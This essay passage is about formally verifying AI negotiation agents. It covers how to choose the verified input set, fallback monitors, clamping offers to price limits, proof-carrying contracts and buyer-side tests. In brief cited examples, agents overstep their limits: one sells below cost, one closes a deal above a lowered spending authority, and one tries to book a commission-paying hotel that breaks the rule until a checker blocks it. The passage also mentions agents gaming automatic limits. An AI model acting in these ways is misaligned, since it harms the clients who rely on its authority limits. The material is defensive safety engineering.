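Better density estimates would not solve this. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even an exact density can't separate normal cases from abnormal ones without further assumptions. Infinitely many regions hold 95% of any continuous distribution, and which one is densest depends on how the inputs are encoded.

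Suppose contracts range from $1,000 to $100,000, and their values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the policy receives the value in dollars, the densest 90% region leaves out contracts above about $63,000. If it receives a fixed $10 delivery charge divided by the value, the densest 90% region leaves out contracts below about $1,600. If it receives the logarithm of the value, the density is the same everywhere, so no 90% region is denser than any other. All three encodings carry the same information, so a programmer's choice of encoding could determine whether the proof covers the largest contracts.

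*Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar gap between common and valid examples in chemistry. Known molecules cover only a fraction of the possible ones, so a generator trained on them rarely produces anything else. The method widens the generator's range using a program that checks single examples. A *strong* checker accepts exactly the valid examples, which in principle lets the generator spread evenly over all of them. If the checker is *weak*, meaning it rejects only some invalid examples, the generator has to stay fairly close to the original data. In a test on molecules, the method increased the variety of shapes and preserved validity better than earlier ways of exploring beyond the data.

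For the seller's numeric inputs, the protocol is close to a strong checker. If its rules are linear, she can give them directly to the verifier and doesn't need a generator to define which bids are legitimate. For messages, any program would be a weak checker, so she would still need human judges if she widened the generator.

Rare cases can also account for most of the revenue. Suppose a seller has made 990 sales of $1,000 and ten of $1 million. The ten large sales are 1% of the cases and 91% of the revenue, and a region that covers 99% of past cases could omit them all. She could weight each sale by its value when she trains and recalibrates the flow, so that the percentage refers to revenue. But the weighted region could still exclude an unusual contract that matters greatly to the client.

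It is reasonable to leave some cases out, because a log contains errors and each addition to the region makes a proof harder. Excluding a situation for its low density seems acceptable only when the possible loss is small and the buyer can't bring the situation about. That would rule out excluding legal bids and times, since the buyer can choose them. If a rare kind of contract is too difficult to verify, the seller should name it, because a buyer can't tell from "95% of past cases" whether the proof covers his contract.

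## Inputs outside the verified set and what the other party can rely on

Any input set the seller can verify will probably leave out some real negotiations, and the policy will still make offers in them. She can add software that takes over in those cases, or that corrects an offer before the buyer sees it. For a fixed price limit, one line of code can correct offers well enough that defining an input set can seem unnecessary.

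### Default offers

On every turn, a *membership test* checks whether the current input belongs to the verified set X. If it does, the policy makes the offer; otherwise, the software makes a default offer that respects the threshold. The seller's original policy never offers below 0.4 when bids don't fall and t is at most 0.95, so the test needs only two comparisons, besides checking that each input lies between 0 and 1. Together, the test and the proof guarantee that offers respect the threshold on every input, including those nobody thought of, though the seller may lose a sale in a situation that X omits.

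Control engineers call this the Simplex principle. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, a monitor switches control from a learned controller to a simple verified one when safety conditions would otherwise fail. A moving machine needs time to recover, so *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses a monitor that looks ahead and starts the fail-safe before the system leaves its certified region. A seller can usually wait until the turn itself to switch, because she can choose each offer afresh.

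Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a system of this kind for aircraft collision avoidance. A large table already contains the right advice for each situation, and small networks compress it. They ran the networks on every point of a grid, about 54,000 points for each network that advises turns and four million for each that advises climbs and descents. The turn networks gave the right advice on 99.65% of the points, and the climb and descent networks on 97.77%. The software first checks a smaller table that holds the right advice for the remaining points. A negotiator has no table of correct offers, so its default will often be worse than a good policy's choice.

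The software rounds each sensor reading to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee applies only to the grid. For a fixed price limit, checking the policy's offer at every grid point would cover every offer it could make, because it would receive only grid points. With 101 values per input, the seller's policy has about 520,000 legal grid points, and a program could run it on all of them without a verifier. With ten bids and the time as inputs, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁵ grid points. Christensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 version that covered the space between grid points by dividing a reduced input space into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers on each.

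Repeating the seller's last offer is usually a safer default than a fixed price, because that offer already respected the seller's limit and the buyer gains nothing by leaving the verified set. Suppose a buyer who would pay 0.45 repeats his bid at t = 0.96, where the policy alone would ask for 0.392. A fixed default of 0.6 respects the limit but loses a sale that a price of 0.4 would have won. A default of 0.4 wins this sale, but a buyer could trigger it on purpose. If the software answers a forbidden falling bid with 0.4 instead of rejecting it, he can get the seller's lowest price in the first minute. The opening offer still needs its own default, since there is no earlier offer to repeat.

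The number of sales lost this way depends on how often real negotiations leave X. Even if X missed only one turn in a hundred, the negotiator could give the default reply at least once in 18% of 20-turn negotiations. It would give that reply much more often with text. If X covered messages only as well as Casadio and colleagues' best verified boxes covered the robot questions, almost four messages in five would get the default reply.

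The software must also be able to test whether an input is in the verified set. If inequalities define the set, checking them takes almost no time. If a normalizing flow defines it, the software can run the flow backwards from the input. With an ordinary generator, the software would have to search for a latent value that produces the input, and that search may be inconclusive.

### Raising low offers to the limit

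The software can instead correct the offer, replacing f(x) with max(f(x), r). Any offer below the limit then rises to the limit, whatever the input and whatever the network does. Here are the results for the original policy, with a limit of 0.4 and a default offer of 0.6 for the membership test:

| Input | Policy alone | Membership test | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated bid, t = 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
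| Repeated bid, t = 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bid falls from 0.5 to 0.3, t = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Taking the maximum changes only offers that break the limit, so it should lose fewer sales. The software has to apply the same limit when the agent accepts a bid. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested agents that buy and sell consumer goods. Even o4-mini occasionally agreed to sell below cost when the buyer's budget was very low, although it made no such mistakes at other budget levels. If a language model writes the messages, the price in the text must also match the corrected offer.

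In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) use a formula to set every price that a freight broker offers, under a hard ceiling. The language model only puts the price into words. In simulations, the formula reached agreement about as often and saved about as much as a 20-billion-parameter model that chose its own prices. That model is small by current standards and the parties negotiated only a price, but the result suggests that a hard rule needn't greatly reduce agreements or savings.

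The maximum doesn't make the policy a good negotiator. A buyer who waits until the deadline still gets the seller's lowest price of 0.4, whereas the retrained policy would hold out for 0.42.

A seller who only wants to keep to a fixed price limit doesn't have to decide what counts as a bargaining situation, because the limit holds even when the input is random noise. Verification remains useful for claims that compare inputs, such as that a higher bid never lowers the asking price. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) adds that verifying the network helps when there is no obvious fallback, but a price limit has one.

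Applying the maximum outside the network moves the commitment into code that the seller could remove. She could instead build it into the network by adding one ReLU, since max(f(x), 0.4) equals 0.4 + max(0, f(x) − 0.4). The buyer could then read the limit off the last layer, but as with a verified network, he would still need to know that this network is making the offers. Hammond and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs of inference as one way to monitor which model an agent's owner is running.

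### Limits that depend on the situation

Many price limits vary. A client may tell the seller never to go below cost, for example, and costs change from job to job. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) distinguishes constraints that are the same for every input from those that depend on it, and designers can enforce both kinds. *CAffNet* (2026) adds a layer that strictly enforces A(x)y ≤ b(x), where y is the network's output and the input x determines the limits. *Pinet* (2025) projects the output onto the set of outputs the input permits. For a single price, the correction is just max(f(x), c(x)), where f(x) is the network's price and c(x) is the cost the software calculates from the input.

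This guarantees that the offer covers c(x), which may not be the client's real cost. Write e(s) for the encoding of a bargaining situation s, and k(s) for the real cost in that situation. The correction is sure to protect the client, whatever the policy does, only if

c(e(s)) ≥ k(s) for every bargaining situation s.

The author again has to make a claim about all bargaining situations, but a smaller one. It concerns only whether the software ever underestimates the cost, not how the policy behaves. If two situations have the same encoding but different costs, c must return the higher cost for both.

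Suppose the client writes "our costs are 0.40 plus delivery", and delivery costs 0.03. If the software reads the cost as 0.40 and the policy asks for 0.42, the maximum keeps the offer at 0.42 and the client loses 0.01. A form with separate fields would help, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two organisations. In another of their examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during talks that last several days. The agent closes a deal above the new limit because it checked its authority only at the start.

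A changing limit can also conflict with the rules of the negotiation. If the seller has offered 0.42 and the client's cost then rises to 0.45, keeping the offer risks a loss, but raising the price withdraws an offer that the buyer may be about to accept. Nguyen and colleagues faced a similar conflict, because new market data can change a broker's target price during a negotiation. Their formula never withdraws an offer, so a broker that has already offered more than the new target stays at that offer. An author who writes "never below cost" therefore has to specify whether this means the cost when the agent makes the offer or when the buyer accepts it.

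### A proof for every action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a proof for each action instead of one for the whole policy. The parties first sign a contract in a formal language. Before the agent can do anything the contract covers, it must prove that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the action. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

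In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of €2,000 and a rule that every hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. The agent can't prove that the booking meets the rule, so the Airlock blocks it. The agent later books a hotel rated 8.

A seller's agent could use the same method for costs. The proof has to cover every state that fits what the agent can see. If the agent's records give an energy cost between 0.20 and 0.22 and a transport cost of 0.20, the proof would have to establish that the offer is at least 0.42. Uncertainty about the cost would then raise the price instead of causing the agent to break its limit.

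Nobody has to define the policy's inputs, and the guarantee holds even for a malicious agent. But the parties need a model of what each tool can do that includes everything that could really happen. The records must also match the world, and the contract must express what the parties meant. An invoice that omits a fuel surcharge would defeat this method just as it would defeat the maximum. Ciliberto and colleagues also require the agent to prove that the model covers the action, because the required condition would hold trivially for an action outside the model, much as the seller's threshold holds over an empty input set.

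An agent can't take even a safe action unless it finds a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theory in the theorem prover Lean, but they haven't measured how long agents take to find proofs or how many useful actions the Airlock blocks. Enforcing a price limit should require only routine arithmetic, so a simpler check may be enough. In *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a planner sets price caps for purchasing agents, and an execution layer validates each action before sending it. The system also logs rejected actions, which would help a seller estimate her lost sales.

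The number of refusals alone could be misleading, because refusing is right when no acceptable deal exists. *TERMS-Bench* reports agreement rates separately for negotiations where an acceptable deal exists and those where none does. A good check would prevent loss-making deals without reducing the number of sound ones.

### Why a seller might choose a narrow set

If the seller uses none of these safeguards, the buyer has to rely on the seller's choice of X. The seller has a reason to choose a narrow X, since an easy proof looks the same as a difficult one in an advertisement. A proof that stops at t = 0.7 covers only inputs where her policy always asks for 0.6. It also lets her claim a firm price and still lower it in the last minutes to save a sale. A buyer who believes the claim may pay 0.6 early, when waiting would have brought the price down to 0.36.

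A membership test changes this incentive. If every input outside X gets a default offer that respects the limit, the buyer can rely on the limit however narrow X is. The seller loses sales if X is narrow, so she has a reason to make it as wide as she can prove. This works only if the buyer can confirm that the test is running. The Airlock's design includes *remote attestation*, which lets both parties check which version of the software a machine is running before they sign.

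Without such a check, the buyer has to find out what X leaves out. If the seller publishes the conditions b ≥ p and t ≤ 0.7, he can see that X excludes the last 30% of the negotiating time and ask about it. If she instead publishes a generator with a million weights, he can't find that gap by reading them. He can test the generator on particular cases, but he'll find the gap only if he thinks to test a late bid.

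Even an inequality such as t ≤ 0.95 is unclear until the parties agree when the clock starts and whether the seller may extend the deadline.

### What the buyer could ask for

The parties could agree on the verified set before the talks. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations define key terms together and test their agents jointly. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using software to look for outcomes that a draft contract permits but the parties didn't intend, and they warn that a party may propose clauses that favour it in unexpected ways. This effort makes sense for a long supply relationship, while for small purchases a marketplace could publish one standard set for all its sellers. Both parties might still overlook the same situation.

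An independent organisation could train the generator, so that the seller couldn't leave out inconvenient records. The organisation would need data from many sellers, who may not want to share it. The generator would be just as hard to interpret, and any gap in it would affect every seller who used it, so a buyer who found one could exploit it repeatedly. Sellers might also look for the organisation whose generator made their proofs easiest.

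Publishing the known omissions takes less effort. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties record each remaining assumption, the evidence for it, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. A seller could state that her proof excludes the last 5% of the negotiating time and contracts above $50,000. This shows buyers what they can't rely on, but also which gaps they could try to exploit, so she should pair each published omission with a default offer. A buyer can't rely on a price limit with secret exceptions, though secrecy is sometimes better for other safeguards. Reid and colleagues, for example, advise hiding what triggers an automatic limit on the use of a shared resource, so that agents can't game it.

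The buyer's own test cases are probably the best way to find omissions that the seller doesn't know about or would rather not mention. He can ask whether X contains each case. If X consists of inequalities or comes from a flow, the answer is a definite yes or no, and one legitimate case outside X is enough to dispute the claim. He could also run the policy, since the same code can run many times on different inputs before the parties deal, as Hammond and colleagues note. A shared collection of tests could be modeled on *TERMS-Bench*, which has 1,800 repeatable negotiations against simulated counterparts whose hidden limits the evaluator knows.

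Such tests may expose private facts. A buyer's test cases could reveal how he plans to bargain, and a seller who can't go below her client's cost won't want to publish that cost. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough funds without revealing its balance. A seller might similarly prove that an offer covers the cost on a signed invoice without showing the invoice, though the buyer would still have to trust whoever signed it.

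For bids and times, where the rules of the negotiation are public, the best way to define the verified set seems to be a short list of inequalities that the buyer has tested on his own cases. If a generator produces the set of costs, the buyer has more reason to accept that set when someone other than the seller trained the generator.

The seller may also need a way to correct a mistake. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments can be too rigid or wrong. If the seller types 0.9 instead of 0.4, the maximum will enforce the wrong limit on every input and turn away almost every buyer. But if she could change the limit at any time, no buyer would have reason to believe it. She could instead publish an expiry date for the limit, or a rule that any change applies only to negotiations that haven't started yet.
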